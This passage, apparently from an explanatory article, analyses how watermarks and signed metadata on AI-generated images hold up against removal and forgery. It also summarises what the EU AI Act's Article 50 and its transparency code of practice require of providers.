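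Combining a watermark with metadata helps much more against removal than against forgery. Suppose that a verifier accepts a picture as AI-made if it finds either signal. Let $r_M$ and $r_W$ be the chances that the metadata and the watermark are missing from an AI picture, and $f_M$ and $f_W$ the chances that an attacker can forge them. If the two losses are independent,

$$P(\text{miss})=r_M\,r_W,\qquad P(\text{successful forgery})\ge\max(f_M,f_W).$$

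If 80% of AI pictures lose their metadata and 5% lose their watermark, and the losses are independent, only 4% lose both. But if a verifier accepts either signal, an attacker who can forge the watermark half the time will succeed at least half the time, however secure the metadata's signature is. Requiring both signals would stop the forger, but it would also reject 81% of the AI pictures in this example.

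A better approach is for the tool to tell the viewer which signal it found, such as a watermark or metadata. The EU's code of practice requires this where technically feasible. But an honest screenshot of an AI picture can have a watermark and no metadata, so missing metadata doesn't prove that the watermark was forged.

A provider can detect forgeries if it keeps complete records of the pictures it generates. If a picture carries the company's mark but resembles nothing in the records, someone probably copied the mark. The records also help if a user replaces their own mark with another customer's, which Li and colleagues report doing, because the provider could find the original picture under that user's account. When Wang and colleagues' system detects a forgery, the provider can also use the mark to find the picture it was copied from, then investigate, change its keys or warn platforms.

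Records can reveal what people made, they take up storage, and they can't cover models that people run on their own computers. Such models are a problem for metadata too. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) exempts providers from keeping the signing key confidential where a local installation makes that impossible. Anyone who extracts the key could sign whatever they like.

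### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December under a regulation that the European Union signed on 8 July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker in *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*.

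The Act leaves the choice of technique open, while the code of practice generally calls for signed metadata together with an invisible watermark for images. Fingerprints and logs are optional, and a provider can't rely on them alone. The code is voluntary, but its signatories include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

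These rules cover forgery as well as removal, though the Act itself does so less directly. The Commission's guidelines define robustness as the ability to distinguish a provider's AI content from other content, including under adversarial attack. A detector fails that test if it attributes a photograph with a forged watermark to the provider, or if it misses an AI picture whose watermark has been removed. The code explicitly requires signatories to assess resistance to "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks" and to measure whether their systems can detect that someone has altered a mark to misrepresent a picture's origin. These requirements are close to what Wang and colleagues ask for.

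However, the code sets no maximum success rate for forgeries. Signatories choose which attacks are plausible for their product, and they test against their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. The guidelines don't require providers to adopt defenses that are still experimental or not yet on the market. A company could therefore comply while using a watermark that researchers have forged, if nothing better is feasible, but it must keep adapting as the technology improves.

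The code's rules on attack tools focus more on removal than on forgery. Signatories promise not to distribute or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings", and to prohibit users from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata. A tool that adds a false watermark to a photograph doesn't obviously circumvent those markings. The promises also bind only the companies that sign the code, and an attacker can work without their help.

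The Commission wants providers to move toward a standard detector that works across companies and ideally runs on the user's own device. This could make forgery easier, because it would give forgers the full access that let Ko and Kim defeat six existing detectors. For now, the code lets providers keep the detector on their own servers, encourages them to limit the number of requests, and calls for access protections where uncontrolled use could compromise the mark. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public marker in each picture that shows which detector to use.
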